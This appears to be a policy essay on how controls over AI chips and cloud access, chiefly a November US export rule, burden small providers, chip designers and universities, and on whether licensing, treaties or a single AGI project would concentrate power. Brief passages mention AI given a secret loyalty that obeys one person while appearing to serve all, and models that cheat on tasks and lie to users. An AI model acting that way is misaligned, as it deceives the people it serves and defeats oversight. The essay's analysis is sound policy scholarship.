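Controls on computing power can favour large companies in four ways. They can impose similar costs on companies of every size. They can exempt some companies because of their size or nationality. Large companies can lobby for rules that suit them. Governments can make cloud providers police customers who are also their competitors. An unexplained refusal also hurts a company with one data centre more than a company with a hundred, which can put its chips elsewhere.

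### A fixed cost divided by the number of chips

Suppose a control costs every provider $2 million a year for lawyers, record-keeping and software that traces who owns each customer. For the Malaysian provider, with 4,000 chips, that comes to $500 a chip. For a provider with 400,000 chips it comes to $5.

Whether $500 is a lot depends on how much a chip earns. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the smaller provider's 2,864 rented chips bring in about $50 million a year, and compliance costs 4% of that revenue. The larger provider would spend 0.04% if it rented out the same share of its chips. A company with a 10% profit margin before this expense would lose 40% of its profit if compliance cost 4% of revenue, but only 0.4% of its profit if compliance cost 0.04%.

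The provider could pass the cost on to its customers, at about $700 for each rented chip. The large US developer would then pay $1.4 million a year for its 2,000 chips, compared with about $14,000 at the larger provider, so it has a good reason to move. If it did, the start-up and the university group would have to cover the whole $2 million, which is about $2,300 a chip, or 13% on top of their rent. They might leave too, if another provider would take them.

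These figures assume that the whole cost is fixed, which is the worst case for a small company. Suppose instead that half of the small provider's $2 million is fixed and the other half comes from a cost of $250 a chip that both providers bear. The small provider still pays $500 a chip, but the larger one now pays about $252, so the small provider pays about twice as much per chip instead of a hundred times as much. Anyone who claims that a rule will crush small companies should therefore say how much of the cost is fixed.

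The November rule creates both fixed costs and costs that grow with the business. Every provider with a foreign data centre needs someone who understands the rule, which National Law Review puts at 132 pages, and a way to count computing power across linked sites. Tracing owners takes longer with more customers, so part of the cost rises as a provider grows. Sellers have similar duties, and Holland & Knight expects a significant burden on companies throughout the supply chain. The $2 million figure is hypothetical, and real figures will be hard to get until providers have completed a few licence applications.

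Waiting for a licence can cost more than the paperwork. If the Malaysian provider had borrowed $40 million at 9% to buy new chips, each month of delay would cost it $300,000 in interest. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre that applies to keep its Chinese-owned customers but has no licence when the 90 days run out. A large provider could move those customers to the United States while it waited, but the Malaysian provider has nowhere else to put them.

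### One data centre under two owners

American customers are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. A company counts as American if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS chose the five countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

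Those reports aren't much of a burden. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists their contents: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the next month.

Suppose customers are losing interest in H100s, and the Malaysian provider wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Its building, staff and customers are the same in both columns below, and only the location of its ultimate parent differs.

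| What the rule requires | Parent in Malaysia | Parent in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to import the 1,000 chips | Yes | No |
| Monthly reports by the supplier | Not under this provision | Yes |
| Licence to keep serving the start-up with 800 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on who owns its customers | Yes | Yes |

A provider with an American parent doesn't need an import licence, but it still has the duties that come with Chinese-owned customers. WilmerHale confirms that the worldwide control on data centres has no exception for American operators. American ownership is still a large advantage, because the American-owned provider can order its chips at once, while the Malaysian-owned one can't promise customers a delivery date until BIS decides on its licence.

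BIS will also judge the Malaysian application partly on things the provider can't change. According to National Law Review, officials will decide case by case, considering how effective Malaysia's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. By contrast, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials start from a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates and for most non-embargoed countries that already needed licences.

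The exemption depends on nationality, so it helps a small American neocloud but not a big Singaporean telephone company. Because the largest cloud companies are American, though, in practice it often favours large companies too. The Malaysian-owned provider might get round its lack of an exemption if the US developer bought the chips and paid the provider only to house them. The provider would then earn rent on a building and give up the more profitable business of renting out computing power.

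American officials have a serious reason to treat the two owners differently. They can fine a US parent, seize its assets and prosecute its managers, but they have much less power over a shell company in Kuala Lumpur. However, nationality is an imperfect guide to smuggling. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran a California company with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China. If companies earned the exemption by passing location checks instead, a Malaysian company could qualify too.

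The new licence requirement for the five countries also has no obvious allowance for small purchases. It applies whatever the chips are for, and most licence exceptions are unavailable, according to National Law Review. A Malaysian hospital buying a single server with eight AI chips would seem to need a licence, unless one of the remaining exceptions applies. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than 24 million TPP without a licence as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale. That is over 1,500 H100s.

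The same preference appears in larger deals. The United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar on 23 November. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). No small private provider in Qatar is part of the deal.

### Chip designers that need approval

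Most companies that design chips have no factory and pay a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. Under US rules, the manufacturer must presume that a chip is a data-centre AI chip, which needs an export licence, if it is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer and meets a test based on the number of transistors. The manufacturer is responsible for showing otherwise.

Until November a factory had several ways to do this. One was for the factory or an approved packaging company to attest to the characteristics of the finished chip. The new rule removes two of these options when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a listed country. The list includes China, Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries. The designer must then generally be "approved" by BIS or "authorized" under its rules. Factories also now need a licence to ship actual data-centre AI chips to any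 destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

According to Holland & Knight, a designer can qualify as authorized only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS trusts. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers of advanced AI chips will "immediately experience disruption" unless they already have approved status. Nvidia said on 30 November that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, The Wall Street Journal reports. An Israeli start-up with a competing chip may have to wait for permission to get it made while Nvidia's chips arrive in large numbers.

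This could entrench established designers even if nobody intended it. When BIS first published a list of approved designers, in January 2025, most were large companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. A big company can also keep selling its existing products during a delay, while a start-up with one design may run out of money.

The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers. A source told Nikkei that the new US chip rule would affect chips for phones and cars and "hit many emerging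 startups in many Asian nations".

This last report is weak evidence. It comes from one unnamed person, and The Vanguard USA got it through another news site. TSMC hasn't confirmed it, and nobody has said how many shipments were held or for how long. The report is plausible given the rule's text, since smartphones and cars use 16-nanometre chips.

BIS has reason to distrust unfamiliar designers. In 2024, a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese design company, turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Checking the designer might have caught that. A fast, published approval procedure would help honest start-ups while keeping such checks in place, and BIS could judge the procedure by how long new companies wait.

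### Who gets to shape the rules

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. An established company may gain a great deal from a barrier to entry, so it has good reason to lobby for one. The companies that the barrier would keep out may not exist yet to oppose it, and their future customers don't know what they would lose.

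Two works from 2023 applied the argument to AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that licensing could protect established companies from competition. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that cheaper training would soon put capable models within reach of people who ignored the licence, while honest newcomers would be kept out. It warned that society would then depend on a few models, and a flaw in one of them would affect everyone who used it.

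Their argument about feasibility is weaker for chips than for models, because it's much harder to obtain 10,000 chips in secret than to copy a file. Their argument about concentration also applies to chips, since a licence to buy chips keeps people out at least as well as a licence to train a model.

The record of lobbying only partly fits the theory that large companies want regulation to protect them. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable AI models, but that the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies. In 2024, however, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill, SB 1047, whose main duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their opposition would be odd if they simply wanted protection, since the bill exempted nearly everyone else. Critics can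 reply that the companies opposed the bill because it burdened them and spared their rivals.

Chip companies have mostly fought controls. Nvidia has campaigned against the Gain AI Act. It has also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud providers and their clients to legal action, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. The November rule could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dominant chip company wrote it.

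Capture can still happen through exemptions. A company may oppose a rule and, once it is coming anyway, ask for an exemption that its competitors won't get. American cloud companies benefit from the exemption for US-owned recipients, but that doesn't show that they asked for it. To find out, one would need the drafts, the records of officials' meetings and the comments that companies filed.

Small companies are also less likely to be heard. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising concerns with the agency, through trade associations or in public comments. A neocloud with thirty employees can send a comment, but it may not know whom to call or even which agency to approach. BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.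 BIS also made the rule effective before it had read any comments, so a small company has to comply before BIS considers its objections.

### Providers that police their competitors

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to AI developers and also sell their own AI models. Under Egan and Heim's scheme for reporting high-risk customers, a developer could have to tell a competitor what it is building and for whom, and the competitor would decide whether the answer was good enough. The provider could gain from this without refusing the customer, for example by spending six weeks on a review just before the customer launched a product.

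The November rule adds to the problem by making providers look into their customers' own customers, so a model developer may have to show its provider a list of its Chinese clients. That list would also be useful to the provider's sales team. Providers could keep it within a separate compliance office, or customers could choose an outside auditor to check their clients and send the provider only the result. The cost of the auditor would again fall more heavily on small customers, unless several of them shared one.

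Something similar is reportedly happening further up the supply chain. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, summarises a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and what each one needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has published no such requirement, so this remains unconfirmed. If the report is true, Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, though a different one from that of the big cloud companies. It has invested in neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and could learn which customers their competitors serve.

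Companies that resell Nvidia's chips have gone beyond what the law requires. Singh, citing CNBC, reports that these resellers have told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they want to keep buying. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse neoclouds that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

A reseller's ban could matter more to the Malaysian provider than the rule itself. Under the rule, the provider could keep the start-up as a customer by taking back 43 chips. If its reseller banned such rentals, it would have to choose between renting out the 800 chips and being able to buy new ones. A cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips has much more bargaining power with its supplier, and could probably insist on the threshold in the rule.

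### Would these companies dominate anyway?

A threshold can exempt small companies from a rule. The 12 million TPP limit partly does this, because a provider with fewer than 758 H100s can't reach it. The Malaysian provider would cross the limit by renting 19% of its chips to restricted companies, and the provider with 400,000 chips by renting 0.19%. Large providers therefore need a licence under this part of the rule more often than small ones. The five-country requirement doesn't exempt small providers, because it applies from the first chip.

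Defenders of controls also point out that the chip and cloud markets were concentrated long before the November rule, with Nvidia dominant in chips and three American companies dominant in cloud computing. No compliance rule caused that concentration. Nvidia had spent years investing in software that developers now depend on, and TSMC's factories cost tens of billions of dollars.

But losing a few small competitors matters most in a concentrated market. Neoclouds had begun to give developers an alternative to the three big cloud companies, and they are the providers most exposed to the new checks. Start-ups that design AI chips are among Nvidia's few potential competitors. A rule can therefore significantly damage competition in these markets even if it hardly changes market shares this year.

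The price of training is a better defence of compute rules. At $2 an hour, the Malaysian provider's 4,000 chips would cost about $37 million over the 195 days needed to match GPT-4, and a $2 million compliance bill would add about 5%. A model that took ten times as much computing would cost about $370 million, and the same bill would add 0.5%. A company that can afford the chips can also afford to comply. So the claim that compute rules keep small companies out of frontier training is mostly wrong, because the price of computing power already keeps them out.

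That defence doesn't apply to companies that aren't trying to train a frontier model. A small company can afford to rent out 4,000 chips, design a specialised chip or adapt an existing model for hospitals. A fixed cost or a six-month wait for a licence could put such a company out of business.

### Telling the rules apart from the cost of chips

If Malaysian-owned providers lose ground to American ones next year, the cause could be the licence requirement or it could be that chips have become too expensive for them. The exemption makes it possible to find out. Both kinds of provider in Malaysia pay similar prices for chips and electricity, but only one needs an import licence. A researcher could compare the share of new chips that goes to locally owned providers before and after 19 November, then do the same in a country outside the requirement, such as India:

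effect of the licence requirement = change in local share in Malaysia − change in local share in India

Suppose the local share fell from 40% to 25% in Malaysia and from 40% to 35% in India. India's 5-point fall would roughly measure whatever was hurting small providers everywhere. The other 10 points of Malaysia's fall would be the estimated effect of the rule.

BIS will soon have much of the Malaysian data. The monthly reports will give the number and type of chips going to American-owned recipients, and licence applications will cover most other recipients. BIS could publish quarterly totals by country and type of owner, with the number of applications approved, refused and undecided, and the median wait for small and large applicants. Nvidia would have to supply the figures for India, or researchers could estimate them from customs records.

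The comparison may overstate the burden for two reasons. Buyers may have rushed to import chips before the rule, which would make the later fall look worse than it was. BIS also chose these five countries because it suspected smuggling there, so some of the lost local buyers may have been smugglers, whose disappearance would count as a success. Results from location checks would help distinguish the smugglers from honest companies that gave up.

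Researchers would also have to wait to measure the effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, makes a similar comparison for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018. A week later, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those services had become 17% more concentrated because websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

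## Weigh the danger of one body controlling computing power

A rule that favours large companies still leaves several of them to compete with each other. A body that decided who could use large amounts of computing power at all would have no rival. Some critics think such a body could become more dangerous than the AI it controls. Their argument has five premises:

1. Future AI may be so powerful that it would be dangerous to let anyone build or use it freely.
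2. To prevent that, somebody must decide who may train such AI, and the practical way to do so is to control the chips.
3. The controller, or the developers it approves, will then have powerful AI that everyone else lacks.
4. That advantage will let them ignore whoever is supposed to restrain them.
5. People whose power nobody can check tend to abuse it.

Supporters of strict control already accept that AI may become very dangerous, so this argument should carry weight with them. The more powerful they expect AI to be, the more power they are offering to whoever controls it.

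### Who gets the full model

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made this case against a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI. He argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes very dangerous, licensing will be unnecessary and will probably help some established companies, but society can live with that. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, people with access to a full model will be able to retrain it for any purpose, while everyone else gets a restricted service such as a chat window. Ambitious people will then try to join the companies that hold the models or the departments that license them, and the licensing board would be, in his words, "potentially the most powerful group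 in the world."

Howard also argues that licensing can't stop models from spreading, because a thief can copy a model for free. This is in tension with his fear of concentration, since a model that leaks to everyone gives nobody an advantage. He answers that companies, governments, criminals and anyone willing to download a stolen copy would have full models, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service. That would be bad, but it is a different danger from rule by a licensing board.

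Howard also doubts that limits on computing power would work. Volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, and he wrote in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in games than in AI. But home connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so the pooled chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. The objection could become more serious if researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips. A regulator would then have to monitor personal computers. Howard quotes a paper that supports monitoring AI chips but calls monitoring personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

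### Centralization without any regulation

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI would centralize power even without regulation. Training the best models is expensive, which favours rich organisations. He also argued that AIs are much easier to control than people, because a developer has more control over an AI than anyone could legally have over an employee. The developer decides everything the AI sees, chooses what to reward in training, can alter its internal workings directly, and can restore it to an earlier state if an experiment goes badly.

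Control of computing power matters because rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order. Pope expects governments, companies and wealthy people to be able to buy loyal AI instead. He thought a model no better than GPT-4 might already be able to read a whole population's messages and pick out the dissenters, and that collecting the messages would be harder. Reading them would also take a lot of chips, which a government that rations chips could reserve for itself.

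Pope doesn't conclude that regulation is bad. A pause that bound all the leading developers equally would reduce centralization, because others could catch up, while one that bound only half of them would help the rest pull further ahead. He worried most about a panel that could refuse applications on vague grounds such as "appropriateness". Political groups would fight to control such a panel, and its staff would lose their power if researchers showed that AI could be made safe. He would let officials refuse applications only for specific safety reasons, based on measurements that are as objective as possible. This is the most useful form of the argument for judging a proposal, because readers can check whom the text binds and on what grounds it lets officials refuse applications.

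### Why the surveillance widens

Suppose that a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and that the cost falls threefold every year. After t years,

cost = $100 million ÷ 3^t

which is about $0.4 million after five years. The rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites research that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by roughly that much each year. If computing is the whole cost and a chip rents for $2 an hour, the three customers of the Malaysian provider would need this many days for the run:

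| Years from now | Cost of the run | US developer (2,000 chips) | Start-up (800 chips) | University group (64 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1,040 | 2,600 | 32,600 |
| 1 | $33 million | 350 | 870 | 10,900 |
| 2 | $11 million | 116 | 290 | 3,600 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 39 | 96 | 1,200 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 13 | 32 | 400 |
| 5 | $0.4 million | 4 | 11 | 134 |

A regulator who wanted to watch everyone able to finish the run within six months could ignore all three customers at first, but would have to add the US developer by the second year, the start-up by the third and the university group by the fifth. If the cost fell more slowly, halving each year, the regulator would still have to add the university group, but only after about eight years.

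The logical end of this is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and economic power, quotes at length. In a world where ordinary people could cause mass destruction, everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, thinks any such scheme would be unworkable and repressive. Nobody has said who would set up, pay for and run it. Few governments would let outsiders watch their scientists, and rogue states would cheat. Researchers working on defences would face the same monitoring as everyone else. Even a scheme that only partly worked could oppress the people within its reach while missing those outside it.

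The policy analyst also wrote in a Technology Liberation Front (2023) post that people were accepting the very real danger of authoritarian control over computing and science to avoid a hypothetical one. Authoritarian government is real, but nobody has yet used control of computing to impose it on the world, so that danger is also hypothetical.

The argument that oversight must keep widening applies only to a regulator who has to keep one fixed ability out of everyone's hands for ever. The regulator could stop once society had defences against that ability. The Intelligence Curse recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Howard similarly thinks securing machines that print DNA would be easier than restricting all the world's computers. If defences against a particular danger took two years to build, the regulator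 in the example would only ever have to watch customers the size of the US developer. If they took five, the regulator would also have to watch the university group. Some dangers may have no good defence, and for those the argument still fully applies.

### A treaty that covers sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone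 with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

Under MIRI's treaty, the Malaysian provider's whole data centre would have to be a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, the start-up could break the ban in seven weeks with its 800 chips. The university group's 64 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in six days, so the group would need approval for ordinary experiments. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the group would have to report its code, data and planned FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve.

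The draft treaty would also restrict research into much more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on FLOP wouldn't be enough for long, and the alternative would be to keep lowering it until it reached home computers. MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of a 1946 American law, which treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment of its discovery. The treaty would subject fewer people to inspection than a limit that reached home computers, but some researchers would lose the freedom to pursue or publish some ideas.

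The draft contains several limits on abuse:

| Limit | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| An executive council, at first only the US and China, acts unanimously, and either can veto the technical staff | The US and China, from each other |
| The staff's director can change thresholds in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval | The council, from its staff |
| Staff see code and data only under supervision, with a log | Developers |
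| Whistle-blowers have confidential ways to report | People inside secret projects |
| Members can leave with 12 months' notice | Members, though they must first give up the capacity to pursue superintelligence |

These limits benefit the two leading powers much more than anyone else. Malaysia would have no veto unless the council admitted it, and it could lose much of its AI hardware if it left the treaty. The treaty would also allow narrow military or cyber attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, as a last resort. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

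Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would create "pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course is riskier. One reason to agree is that the ban would also apply to the treaty's leaders, so they wouldn't have a superintelligence that others lacked. Howard's worry about a privileged few having full models therefore applies less to the treaty than to licensing, although the council could still use its power over chips to put pressure on other countries.

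Thierer's prediction that most countries would never agree also needs revising. He noted that governments were spending more on AI every year, and he has been right so far that they wouldn't cap their own computing. But the United States has limited other countries' computing since 2022 without any global body. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt work without worldwide adoption. That is plausible, given how few companies make the chips. The treaty could then bind people whose governments never consented to it.

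### One project or several

Other proposals would concentrate AI development instead of stopping it. The Intelligence Curse cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the government to lock down the AI companies and launch a single "Project". This would combine the chips of competing companies, so the same people would control most of the computing power and the best AI.

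Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across intellectual tasks. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, uses three points to compare one Western AGI project with several.

A single project would have no Western rival to race against, so it might take more care. But governments could also slow down several projects by regulating them, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause, but it could also provoke China to pool its own.

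**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more attractive target.

Forethought finds the effect on power clearer. With one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it. The public would probably get worse AI, because the project would have no competitors pushing it to sell its best systems. The project would also work more closely with the government, partly merging two centres of power. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. But the project or the politicians who control it could later reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors must keep serving its customers to survive.

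Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad" because of this concentration, though it says it is very uncertain. It calls the work a rough research note, and there is no past AGI project to test the guess against. The argument about outsiders is still persuasive, because a government that promises to listen to critics can't easily replace rival engineers who understand the technology and would benefit from finding a fault.

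The worst outcome would be an AI-enabled coup, the subject of a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought's earlier note describes two ways in which a single project makes a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the most advanced systems to themselves, and no competitor would have anything similar. Someone could also give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but obeyed one person when it mattered. Independent experts would be more likely to discover this if there were several projects. A company could still build in a secret loyalty, but other companies would have comparable AI with which to resist.

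### The power that companies would have anyway

Defenders of control reply that power would be unevenly spread without it too. Howard himself expects big AI companies to get bigger without licensing, because they can use their best models to build better ones and their products bring in more data. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak worries that concentration could be the "default path". He points out that computers shrank from room-sized machines until ordinary people could own one, while AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive.

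Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, sees a drift towards a world in which a few private companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier of AI. The general warning about unchecked power doesn't show that public control would concentrate power more than these companies will.

Compute limits can also restrain the strongest actor. If one developer can afford training runs ten times larger than its nearest rival's, a cap at the rival's level removes that advantage without restricting smaller developers. To work as a check on power, the cap has to cover the government's own projects, including military ones. American export rules instead favour the country's own companies when they exempt American-owned data centres from a licence that Malaysian ones need.

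A cap can also preserve the leaders' advantage. MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. If the treaty left those in use and banned new runs above 10^24, their owners would keep models that nobody else was allowed to build. Pope's point that a pause lets others catch up holds only if the others are allowed to train models as large as the leader's. Designers could address this by setting the cap at the size of the largest existing run, or by requiring the leaders to share access.

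A third reply is that licensing several projects differs from running one. A licensing office can refuse an applicant but has no powerful models of its own, and the companies it regulates have the knowledge and motive to complain. The difference is smaller if the office can refuse without giving reasons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials cited a cybersecurity risk, and that weeks later they pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The officials hadn't published a standard for either decision.

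Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the government was right to act on an urgent risk but had only one legal tool, which it used after Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost access to the technology overnight. Fable 5 was back within weeks. The case concerned access to models, not chips, but it shows how quickly a government can shut off a service that people in other countries depend on. It also shows some of the benefit of several centres of power, because companies and foreign politicians could criticise the decision openly while their own systems kept running.

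| Arrangement | Who would have the most capable AI | Who could resist or expose abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Little control | The few companies that can afford it | Rival companies, governments and courts |
| Licences for several projects | The approved developers | Rival developers, and courts if officials must give reasons |
| A treaty to halt development | Whoever owned the best models when it began | Mainly the US and China, against each other |
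| A single project | The project and the government behind it | Few outsiders with the technical knowledge |

### The premises that decide it

The critics' case depends on the claim that a controller will escape its limits once it has an advantage. If the limits would hold, an office that licenses AI is no more alarming than one that licenses nuclear power stations. Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and supporters of a single project should answer this. The objection is much weaker against an office that licenses a few very large training runs, because the office never acquires the AI that would let it ignore a court.

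The case for strict control depends on the claim that society can't defend itself if powerful AI spreads freely. Howard trusts that most people are good and that experts with open access to the best models could protect everyone else. That may work for software flaws, which defenders can also find and fix, but it is less convincing for an engineered disease. He also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. By February 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system around the middle of 2030. The two forecasts define AI differently, but the newer one suggests there is much less time.

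MIRI and Pope disagree more fundamentally about whether developers can make a superintelligent AI do what they want. Pope expects even simple training methods to keep working, and noted that each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 had been better behaved than the last. Scher and colleagues answer that models still cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Both sides are extrapolating from AI much weaker than superintelligence. If Pope is right, the main danger is whoever controls the AI, and a worldwide halt would give governments a great deal of power to prevent a problem that engineers could solve. If MIRI is right, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence, because nobody would control it.

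On Pope's view, a single project would be a dangerous concentration of power, and on MIRI's it would be a better-funded route to disaster. Its supporters must instead assume that one careful developer would succeed where several in a hurry would fail. Forethought's analysis of racing gives that assumption only weak support.

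## Check the effect on university research

Universities mostly use too little computing power to concern the people who write compute rules. They had also fallen far behind industry before those rules existed, so an assessor has to separate a control's effect on universities from the effect chip prices would have had anyway.

### The gap is older than the controls

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called this gap the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had participated more in major AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. They attributed the difference between large firms and less elite universities to unequal access to computing power.

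Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked at 650 notable models. Of the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, academic labs made about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one.

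Most of this decline came before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls did not cause it. Besiroglu and colleagues blame the cost of chips, a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, and the close ties between industry labs and cloud companies. They add that academics often study questions that need less computing.

The gap has not closed since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none that came from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (graphics processors such as the H100) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

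Published papers report a similar number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. But papers tend to understate the total. In the 140 cases where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, partly for experiments they left out.

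Price alone could explain such small numbers. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, four H100s running all year cost about $70,000, and the university group's 64 cost $1.1 million. According to Allen and Taufer, the median major research university in the American states that have traditionally won little federal research money spends $6.1 million a year on all computing research. A cluster of 64 chips would take 18% of that.

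Compliance costs are small by comparison. If the Malaysian provider passed on its hypothetical $2 million bill at $700 a chip, the group would pay about $45,000 more for its 64 chips. On a fixed budget, it could rent 61, or about 56 if the large US developer left and the remaining customers had to share the bill. If the price of chips doubled, it could rent only 32.

### Do a few chips make much difference?

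Influential research doesn't always need many chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the papers that gave enough detail about their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the computing power in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and conference, ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

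So the group would probably keep its standing if it lost three chips. But the data can't include projects that nobody could afford to start, and they record the size of the largest set-up a paper reported, not how long it ran.

Citations are also a poor measure of how well universities serve the public by checking the claims of AI companies. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics who can't train or test the largest models will be unable to scrutinise them. Academics can study open-weight models, but only those that companies choose to release. Anyone who supports compute governance because AI is dangerous should want this checking to continue, and it needs more computing power than most academic work.

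### Which rules apply to a university directly

| Rule or proposal | Where it starts to apply | The group's 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties in the EU's AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Would need nearly 17 years at 30% of peak speed |
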